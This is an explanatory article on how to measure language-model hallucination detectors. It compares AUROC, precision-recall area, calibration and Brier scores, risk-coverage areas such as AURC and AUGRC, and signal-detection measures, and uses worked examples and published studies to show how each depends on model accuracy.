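The curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing. Lowering the threshold past a wrong answer moves the curve up by 1/3, and lowering it past a correct answer moves it right by 1/4. The curve has a height of 1/3 for the first quarter of its width and a height of 1 for the rest, so the area under it, the AUROC, is 1/12 + 9/12 = 10/12, or about 0.83.

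Counting pairs gives the same number. Three wrong answers and four correct ones make 12 pairs. The wrong answer with a score of 0.9 outscores all four correct answers, and the wrong answers with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 outscore three each, so the wrong answer scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs. The two methods agree because each correct answer adds a strip of width 1/4 to the area, and the strip's height is the share of wrong answers that score higher than that correct answer.

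A tie counts as half a pair. Ties matter for a yes-or-no detector because all its flagged answers tie with one another, and so do all its unflagged ones. The detector in the 1,000-answer example ranks a wrong answer above a correct one in 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of pairs and ties in another 34%. Its AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80, which equals its balanced accuracy, as is true of any yes-or-no detector.

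AUROC does not depend on the model's accuracy. Replacing each correct answer in the table with ten copies of itself raises the accuracy, but the wrong answer then has the higher score in 100 of the 120 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.83. Precision at a threshold of 0.4, however, falls from 3/4 to 3/13.

Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for their best activation classifier on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.71 for semantic entropy. An AUROC of 0.90 means that, given a random invented name, date or citation and a random genuine one, the classifier gives the invented one the higher score nine times in ten.

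A model's accuracy still affects how precisely an evaluation can measure AUROC. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) asked two small models 200 trivia questions each. One answered 12 correctly and the other 5. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so every pair included one of those few correct answers. For semantic entropy on the more accurate model, the AUROC was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.86. AUROC is also hard to measure precisely for highly accurate models, because they give few wrong answers.

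### The precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve also covers every threshold, but it plots precision against the detection rate, or recall. Average precision, a common way to compute the area under this curve, is the mean of the precision at each wrong answer. For the seven answers, it is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81. With ten copies of each correct answer, it is (1 + 2/12 + 3/13) / 3 = 0.47.

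A detector that flags answers at random picks wrong ones in proportion to how common they are. Its precision therefore equals the hallucination rate at every threshold, and so does its area under the precision-recall curve, apart from sampling noise. This chance level is 0.30 for the model with a base accuracy of 0.70 and 0.05 for the model with a base accuracy of 0.95.

As a result, detectors with similar precision–recall areas can differ greatly in how well they rank answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. On MedGemma-4B, which hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, a detector called RadFlag had a precision–recall area of 0.73 but an AUROC of 0.37, so it ranked answers worse than chance. On Lingshu-32B, which hallucinated in 44.1%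 of its answers, a detector based on token probabilities had almost the same precision–recall area, 0.75, but an AUROC of 0.75.

A low area under the precision-recall curve can likewise be far above chance. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tested detectors on finding the exact token where a hallucination begins. Only 2.4% of tokens were such starting points, so the chance level was about 0.024. The best detector in one comparison had an area of 0.37, about 15 times the chance level, and an AUROC of 0.93.

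*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) divides the area under the precision-recall curve by the error rate to compare detectors across models. A detector that guesses at random then scores 1 on every model, but the maximum score still depends on the error rate. A perfect detector would score 20 on a model with an error rate of 5% and 2 on a model with an error rate of 50%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that show where accuracy enters. In the terms used here, with t as the score of a randomly chosen wrong answer,

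AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

precision–recall area = 1 − A × average of f(t) / g(t).

Here f(t) is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is t, and g(t) is the share of all answers that the detector flags at that threshold. For the seven answers, f(t) is 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 1/6, so the AUROC is again 5/6. The base accuracy does not appear in the AUROC formula, but it appears twice in the formula for the precision–recall area, as A and within g(t), which pools wrong and correct answers.

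Researchers often recommend the precision–recall area when one class is rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, supports this with a simulation in which the AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is 0.32. Anyone who saw only the AUROC might expect most flags to be right. McDermott and colleagues reply that rarity is not a good reason to prefer the precision–recall area. Dividing by g(t) gives extra weight to ranking mistakes near the top of the list, where the detector has flagged few answers. That suits an operator who can review only the highest-scoring answers, whether hallucinations are rare or common, but not one whose main concern is missing hallucinations with low scores.

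The extra weight can also favour some groups of cases over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, then repeatedly adjusted the scores to increase the area under the precision–recall curve. Ranking improved in the group with more positives, and in one version of the experiment it got worse in the other group. A developer who tuned a hallucination detector this way might improve it on topics where the model often errs but make it worse on topics where the model rarely does.

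### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration depends on the scores' values because it measures how closely reported probabilities of error match actual error rates.

The usual measure of calibration is the **expected calibration error**. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by the reported probability that they are wrong, then finds the gap in each bin between the average reported probability and the actual share of wrong answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

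A detector that always reports the average error rate, like Cacioli's hypothetical Model A, has a calibration error of 0, because all the answers fall into one bin and the reported probability is right for that bin. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that a score can also rank answers almost perfectly but be badly calibrated. They surveyed 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against the correctness of answers, and 81 report only ranking measures.

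A more accurate model can also lower the calibration error without any change in the detector. If a detector reports a 5% probability of error for every answer, its calibration error is 0.25 when the model's accuracy is 0.70 and 0 when it is 0.95. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of models on several datasets and found that the larger a model's advantage in accuracy, the larger its apparent advantage in calibration tended to be. The correlation between the differences in accuracy and in calibration error was −0.67.

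The **Brier score** combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of error and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so lower is better. Allan Murphy split it into three parts in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Take all the answers with the same reported probability p, and let q be the share of them that are wrong. Their average squared error is

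q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the calibration gap. The term q(1 − q) is what would remain if the detector had reported q itself. Averaged over all the answers, it equals A(1 − A) minus the average of (q − (1 − A))², because 1 − A is the overall share of wrong answers. Therefore

Brier score = average (p − q)² − average (q − (1 − A))² + A(1 − A).

The Brier score can be split into three parts called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so 0 is best. Resolution measures how well the detector divides the answers into groups with different error rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on the model's accuracy. It is 0.21 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.0475 at 0.95.

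The three-score detector from the previous section shows how much this term matters. At a base accuracy of 0.70, the error rates among answers with high, medium and low scores are 0.72, 0.30 and 0.07. At 0.95, they fall to 0.24, 0.05 and 0.01. The table compares a detector that reports the right probabilities for each model with one that keeps the old probabilities after the upgrade.

| Base accuracy | Reported probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
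|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Right for this model | 0 | 0.0686 | 0.2100 | 0.1414 |
| 0.95 | Right for this model | 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0475 | 0.0420 |
| 0.95 | Kept from the old model | 0.0495 | 0.0055 | 0.0475 | 0.0915 |

The AUROC is 0.825 in all three rows, but the Brier score improves after the upgrade even if the operator keeps the old probabilities, which are now badly wrong. Removing the uncertainty term from the Brier score would not make it independent of the model's accuracy, because the resolution term also shrinks when the model makes fewer errors.

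Resolution does not measure ranking either. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction. A detector that reports 0 for every wrong answer and 1 for every correct one has the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of 0.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. In half of that range, the detector flags more than half of the correct answers, which few operators would accept. False-alarm rates up to 0.05 make up a twentieth of the range, so raising the detection rate by 0.60 throughout that part would add only 0.03 to the AUROC.

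A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when false alarms must be kept low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's activations while the model works as an agent. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught only 64% of positive cases, below the 80% minimum set in advance.

Two detectors can also have nearly the same AUROC but differ greatly at low false-alarm rates. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B did so in *SPARC* (2026), a test of matching spoken text to its speaker. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, GPT-5-mini detected 27.7% of true matches and Llama detected 13.3%. At 0.1%, they detected 12.1% and 1.1%. Part of the gap may come from coarse scores. If a model keeps giving the same few round numbers, many answers tie for the top score, and no threshold can flag only some of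 them. Language models that judge hallucinations could have the same problem.

An evaluation should therefore report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Like AUROC, this detection rate does not depend on the model's accuracy, but it describes a threshold that someone might use. The operator can choose the limit by working out how many false alarms it would allow. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does this for industrial plants, where a detector that checks a reading every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three. For an assistant that gives 9,500 correct answers a day, a rate of 1% would mean 95 false alarms.

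Some published limits are looser. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that its hallucination detector catches 66% to 88% of errors on three datasets with a false-alarm limit of 30%. That limit would allow 2,850 false alarms a day on the assistant's answers.

A detection rate measured at a single low false-alarm rate can be noisy. With 100 correct answers in the test, one high-scoring answer determines the threshold for a 1% limit. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The average is steadier but harder to convert into a number of alarms. Reporting the detection rate at two or three limits, each with a confidence interval, would serve most readers better.

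The operator also needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which depends on how often the model is wrong. The evaluation should therefore give precision at the hallucination rate expected in use, not the rate in the test set. A detector with a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a precision of 0.875 on a test set where half the answers are wrong, but 0.27 if 5% are wrong.

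*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, including 20 in which experts had found hallucinations. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, without such training, caught 17, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Their balanced accuracies are close, at 0.89 and 0.92. But the Qwen detector flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right, while Claude's figures imply about 20 flags, of which 17 were right. An editor who must not miss a hallucination might still choose Qwen, since reading 272 reviews is much less work than reading 1,161.

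### Choosing a measure

The table assumes that the detector's score distributions for wrong and correct answers stay the same when the model's accuracy changes.

| Measure | Depends on the threshold? | Depends on base accuracy? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Yes | No | What share of wrong answers does the detector flag? |
| False-alarm rate | Yes | No | What share of correct answers does it flag? |
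| Balanced accuracy | Yes | No | How well does it do on wrong and correct answers, counted equally? |
| AUROC | No | No | How often does a wrong answer outscore a correct one? |
| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Set by the chosen limit | No | How many wrong answers can it catch within a limit on false alarms? |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | What share of flags are right? |
| F1 | Yes | Yes | Are precision and the detection rate both high on this set of answers? |
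| Matthews correlation coefficient | Yes | Yes | How closely do flags and errors coincide on this set? |
| Share of correct verdicts | Yes | Yes | How often is the detector right on this set? |
| Precision–recall area | No | Yes | How high is precision on average as the detector catches more errors? |
| Expected calibration error | No | Yes | Do the reported probabilities match the actual error rates? |
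| Brier score | No | Yes | How close are the reported probabilities to the outcomes? |

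## How is the benefit of withholding flagged answers measured?

In the 1,000-answer example, withholding the 280 flagged answers leaves 72% of the answers visible and cuts the error rate among them from 30% to 12.5%. The **risk–coverage curve** shows how these two percentages change with the threshold. To draw it, evaluators sort the answers by detector score and withhold the riskiest first. After each step, they plot the error rate among the remaining answers (vertical axis) against coverage, the share of answers still shown (horizontal axis).

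Among the seven answers in the previous section, the wrong ones scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct ones scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

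The error rate does not fall at every step. Withholding the answer that scored 0.7, which is correct, raises it from 0.33 to 0.40.

Some studies report only a few points on the curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a score obtained by asking a model to check its own answer. With the open model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% using this score and 36.9% using a score based on average token log-likelihood. An operator who tolerates a 10% error rate could show 46% of the answers with the self-check score, but fewer than 1% with the log-likelihood score. The difference looks much larger in the second comparison, although both comparisons come from the same two curves.

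### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarised the curve by the area under it, the **AURC**. For the seven answers, this is 0.20, the average of the last column in the table. A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the expected error rate if the operator picks the coverage at random.

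Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or **AURAC**, in their work on semantic entropy. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers instead of their error rate, so AURAC is 1 − AURC, here 0.80. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well one can predict a language model's errors, uses the same kind of area and notes that a perfect language model maximises it. A model that is always right would have an AURAC of 1 with any detector.

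Both areas therefore depend heavily on the base accuracy, A. If a detector ranks answers at random, the error rate stays at 1 − A on average whatever the coverage, so the AURC is 1 − A. A perfect detector withholds every wrong answer before any correct one. For a large test set, Geifman and colleagues show that its AURC is

(1 − A) + A ln A.

At a base accuracy of 0.70, the AURC is 0.300 for random ranking and 0.050 for perfect ranking. At 0.95, these values are 0.050 and 0.001. An AURC of 0.05 can therefore result from perfect ranking on the less accurate model or random ranking on the more accurate one. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) illustrates this objection to AURC with the same value.

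### Taking out the model's share

Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers from the detector's AURC. A perfect ranking of the seven answers has an AURC of 0.137, so the **excess AURC** is 0.202 − 0.137, or about 0.064. A perfect detector scores 0 on every model, but a random detector's score still depends on the model's accuracy, A. It is −A ln A, which is 0.250 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.049 at 0.95.

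Cattelan and Silva's **normalised AURC** divides the excess by the excess of a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ranking of the seven answers scores 0.22.

By contrast, a higher **prediction rejection ratio** is better, with 1 for perfect ranking and 0 for random ranking, but the name is used for two different quantities. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), which deals with machine translation and speech recognition, assumes that a human corrects every rejected output. Its curve plots the errors left among all the answers, including the corrected ones. The ratio is the area between the detector's curve and the random one, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random one. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the model's accuracy cancels out.

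*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating language models' uncertainty, instead plots the average quality of the remaining answers, as does *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). For right-or-wrong answers, that ratio is 1 minus the normalised AURC. On the seven answers, the first version gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.78.

Some papers also use only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops after the first 50% of rejections, because few operators would withhold more than half of the answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. Comparing two published ratios therefore requires checking both the curve and the cut-off. One advantage of the ratio over AUROC is that it also works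 for graded quality, such as that of a translation or summary.

### Counting the wrong answers that get through

The vertical axis of the risk–coverage curve is the number of wrong answers shown divided by the number of answers shown. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) instead divides by the number of all answers, including those withheld. The result, called **generalised risk**, is the probability that an answer is both wrong and shown. The area under the generalised risk curve, the **AUGRC**, averages this probability over all coverages.

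The formula for the AUGRC follows from the average rank of the errors. Order the answers from safest to riskiest, and let u be the share of all answers that rank safer than a given wrong answer. The operator shows that wrong answer whenever coverage is above u, which is a share 1 − u of the horizontal axis. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of all answers, so

AUGRC = (1 − A) × (1 − average u).

Two groups of answers can rank safer than a wrong one. Correct answers make up A of the total, and on average a share of them equal to the AUROC ranks safer. The other wrong answers make up 1 − A, and on average half of them rank safer. Therefore

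average u = A × AUROC + ½(1 − A),

and substituting this into the first line gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A × (1 − A) + ½(1 − A)².

The second term is the score of a perfect detector. It is above 0 because even a perfect detector must accept some wrong answers once coverage exceeds A. The seven answers give an AUGRC of 0.133, of which 0.092 comes from this term.

Traub and colleagues also describe the AUGRC as the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and the detector ranks the wrong one as safer. But by their formula, the AUGRC is half that probability.

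Because accuracy enters both terms, it can outweigh a large difference between detectors:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| First term | 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036 | 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.021 |
| Second term | ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 | ½ × 0.09 = 0.045 |
| AUGRC | 0.041 | 0.066 |

Lower scores are better, so the system with the far weaker detector wins. System 2 could not beat System 1 even with a perfect detector, which would give it a score of 0.045. System 1 would beat the current System 2 even if System 1's detector ranked answers at random, which would give it 0.050.

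### Should the measure include the model's accuracy?

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the measure should reflect model accuracy whenever the underlying models differ, because the user gets the combined result of the model and its confidence score. They trained an image classifier that labelled 95.3% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. They then counted the 300 correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, without changing any confidence scores. The altered system is never more accurate than the original at any threshold. Yet its AUROC rises from 0.937 to 0.981, because the added errors all have low confidence and are easy to catch. Its AURC, where lower is better, rises from 0.0044 to 0.0061, which ranks the original system as better, as Ding and colleagues wanted.

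The concern is that a developer could raise the AUROC by making the model worse. Using the excess AURC would not prevent this, since it also improves, from about 0.0033 to 0.0030. The AUGRC correctly worsens, from 0.0039 to 0.0043 by the formula above. The higher AUROC is still accurate, because the altered system's errors are easier to separate from its correct answers, and the AUROC measures only that. The experiment shows that the AUROC alone is a bad way to choose a system.

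Traub and colleagues agree that a measure for complete systems should include accuracy, but they object to the AURC because it gives too much weight to confident errors. Suppose a wrong answer is in position t out of N, counting from the safest. It is one of the k answers shown for every k from t to N, and each time it adds 1/k to the error rate. Its contribution to the AURC is therefore

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N).

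With 1,000 answers, an error in first place counts about 11 times as much as one in 500th place in the AURC, but only twice as much in the AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the equivalent AURC weight for a continuous score as −ln u, where u is the fraction of answers ranked higher. This weight grows without limit as u approaches 0.

As a result, the AURC can improve when both the model and the detector get worse. Consider two systems with 20 answers each:

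| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers, from the safest | 1, 19, 20 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Base accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.080 |

System 2 is less accurate and has the lower AUROC, but its AURC is much better. System 1's AURC comes almost entirely from one error, in the answer ranked safest. Favoring System 2 on this basis is defensible, because an operator who shows only the ten safest answers would get one error from System 1 and none from System 2.

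Traub and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, one confidence score had a better AURC than another, even though the other had higher accuracy and better ranking. The reversal came from a few of the most confident errors, on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six image datasets. They did not test language models, but a few wrong correctness labels on high-confidence answers would distort a hallucination detector's AURC in the same way.

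To compare the confidence scores themselves, Cattelan and Silva normalise AURC to remove the effect of the model's accuracy. They studied 84 image classifiers and adjusted only how each one computed its confidence. One of the worst, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not get its error rate below 5% at any coverage. After the adjustment, it reached 2% while answering 55% of cases, and its normalised AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.17. Its accuracy had not improved, so the whole gain came from better ranking of its answers by confidence.

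After this tuning, the rank correlation between the classifiers' AURC and their accuracy was close to 1, so the AURC provided little information beyond accuracy. The normalised AURC also tended to be better for more accurate classifiers, which Cattelan and Silva take to mean that better models are better at predicting their own failures. Part of that trend may come from the measure itself. The table below applies the measures to the three-score detector from earlier, which has an AUROC of 0.825 at both accuracies.

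| Measure | Base accuracy 0.70 | Base accuracy 0.95 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.126 | 0.015 | How error-prone are the answers shown, averaged over all coverages? |
| AUGRC | 0.082 | 0.010 | How likely is an answer to be both wrong and shown, averaged over all coverages? |
| Excess AURC | 0.075 | 0.013 | How much would a perfect ranking of these answers lower the AURC? |
| Normalised AURC | 0.30 | 0.27 | Where does the ranking lie between perfect (0) and random (1) for this model? |
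| Prediction rejection ratio, errors corrected | 0.65 | 0.65 | How well does the detector separate wrong answers from correct ones? |

An operator choosing between complete systems needs the AURC or AUGRC, or preferably the error rate at the coverage they plan to use. A researcher who claims to have built a better detector needs the last row or the AUROC, which give the same information. The normalised AURC comes close to measuring the detector alone, but here it falls from 0.30 to 0.27 even though the detector separates correct from incorrect answers equally well throughout.

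### When some errors cost more than others

With simple right-or-wrong labels, all of these measures count every error alike. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets two wrong, a quiz answer and a drug dose. It ranks the quiz error second safest and the dosage error ninth. A second system gives the same answers but swaps those two ranks. Both rankings have the same sequence of right and wrong answers, so the two systems have the same accuracy, AUROC, AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC. But if the operator withholds the two riskiest answers, the first system shows the quiz error and the second shows the wrong dose.

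Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, prove the general result. If the two errors cost L_a and L_b and stand s − r places apart among n answers, swapping them changes the area under a curve of average usefulness by

(s − r) × (L_b − L_a) / n²,

while the AURC stays the same.

Weighting each error in the AURC by the loss it would cause only partly solves the problem. In an example from Lei and colleagues, one answer has a 10% chance of being correct and would cause a loss of 0.1 if wrong. Another has a 90% chance and would cause a loss of 1. Their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so minimizing the weighted AURC means showing the first answer before the second. This order ignores the value of a correct answer, even though the second answer is nine times as likely to be correct.

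The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half have answers and come from 17 existing datasets, and the other half call for a refusal, for example because information is missing. To set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, language models compared four questions at a time and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into penalties ranging from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. On 1,500 of the questions, the ranking by penalty had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the judgments of 25 people.

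A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses the penalty set for that question, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points. UtilityAUC keeps the responses with the highest confidence and replaces the rest with refusals. It averages the points over all coverages, meaning the shares of responses kept, and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. EURO, a measure from *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), also scores usefulness, but it varies the value of a correct abstention instead of the coverage. According to Lei and colleagues, EURO applies each such value to all questions alike, so it doesn't need a penalty for each question but can't account for a wrong answer doing more harm in a prescription than in a quiz.

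Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models. Five of them show the main result, that higher accuracy does not reliably bring higher usefulness:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
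| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

This comparison is between usefulness and accuracy, not usefulness and the AURC, so the argument against the AURC rests on the proof. It also provides little evidence about detectors, because the only confidence score in these runs was whether the model had answered or refused, and half of the questions called for a refusal, which gave a cautious model a large advantage.

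A smaller experiment comes closer to testing detection because it held the responses fixed and changed only the score. On 3,000 of the questions, replacing the answered-or-refused score with the model's stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065 across five models. Using token probabilities, which Lei and colleagues could test only on two small open models, raised it by 0.011 to 0.068. Using agreement between repeated samples changed it by −0.015 to +0.002 on the same two models.

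## Can detectors be compared across models of different accuracy?

AUROC does not depend on how many errors a model makes, but it does depend on what kind of errors they are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and gets 300 wrong. Of these errors, 200 are easy to spot, and each outscores a randomly chosen correct answer 95% of the time. The other 100 are confident misconceptions. The detector cannot tell them from correct answers, so each outscores a correct answer only 50% of the time. The AUROC is the average over all the errors:

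(200 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.50) / 300 = 0.80.

A better model now gets 180 of the easy cases right, which leaves 20 easy errors and the same 100 misconceptions. If the new correct answers get the same range of scores as the old ones, the AUROC becomes

(20 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.50) / 120 = 0.575.

The model's accuracy has risen from 0.70 to 0.88. The detector spots each kind of error exactly as well as before, but its AUROC has fallen almost to chance. If the improvement had removed all the misconceptions instead of the easy errors, the AUROC would have risen to 0.95.

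### Do better models make errors that are harder to detect?

Some evidence suggests that the example is realistic. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

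Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUROC across four models and two question sets (trivia and science).

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
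| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and these errors show none. The drop for the activation classifier is more informative, because the definition does not involve activations.

For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones, close to the 0.95 and 0.50 in the example. With the example's two mixes of errors, its overall AUROC would fall from about 0.79 to 0.59.

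A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues also gave the classifier another model's activations from processing the same answer, its AUROC on these errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern with language models as judges. They had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, judges caught a smaller share of the errors (a lower detection rate), but the writer's strength had little effect on how often they accepted correct solutions. On harder problems, judges rejected more correct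 solutions (a higher false-alarm rate) and were not consistently better or worse at catching wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC can be compared across models. According to *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), AUROCs for detecting errors "cannot be directly compared between different models", because each model gets different cases wrong, so each detector is tested on a different problem.

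*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends AUROC as a way to rank models. It responds to the experiment by Ding and colleagues, who raised a classifier's AUROC by making some of its predictions wrong without changing their confidence scores. A real confidence score depends on the prediction, so changing the prediction would probably have changed the score too. Among 484 real models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate.

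These figures show that less accurate models do not generally get higher AUROCs. The objection from 2020 still applies, since even two equally accurate models can make different kinds of errors. Comparing AUROCs across models can show which model's errors are easier to catch with its own detector, but not which detector is better.

### Separating judging from answering

Signal detection theory can correct for differences in accuracy. It separates the first-order (Type-1) task of answering the question from the second-order (Type-2) task of judging one's own answer. Servajean and Servajean (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*.

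Suppose a model must say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, x. The values of x follow one normal curve for positive sentences and another, with a lower average, for negative ones. The model says "positive" when x is above a fixed criterion. First-order sensitivity, written **d′** ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

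d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive).

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the shares are 84% and 16%, d′ is 0.99 + 0.99, or about 2.

The model's confidence in an answer should depend on how far x is from the criterion. The **second-order AUROC** is the AUROC of this confidence as a hallucination detector, with lower confidence treated as a stronger sign of hallucination.

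The table shows the highest second-order AUROC that the theory allows for three values of d′, if the criterion is halfway between the averages and confidence uses all the information in x.

| d′ | Share of answers correct | Highest second-order AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

When the two averages are far apart, most correct answers come from values of x well beyond the criterion, while errors come from values just on the wrong side of it, so distance from the criterion separates correct answers from errors well. A model can therefore have a higher second-order AUROC only because the first-order task is easier for it.

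In this theory, higher accuracy raises the AUROC, but in the example at the start of this section, higher accuracy lowered it. No single correction for accuracy could be right in both cases.

**Meta-d′** corrects for first-order sensitivity within the theory. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 but a second-order AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of about 1 would have the same AUROC, so the model's meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is then about 0.5, which means the model's confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio of 1 would mean it reflects all of that evidence.

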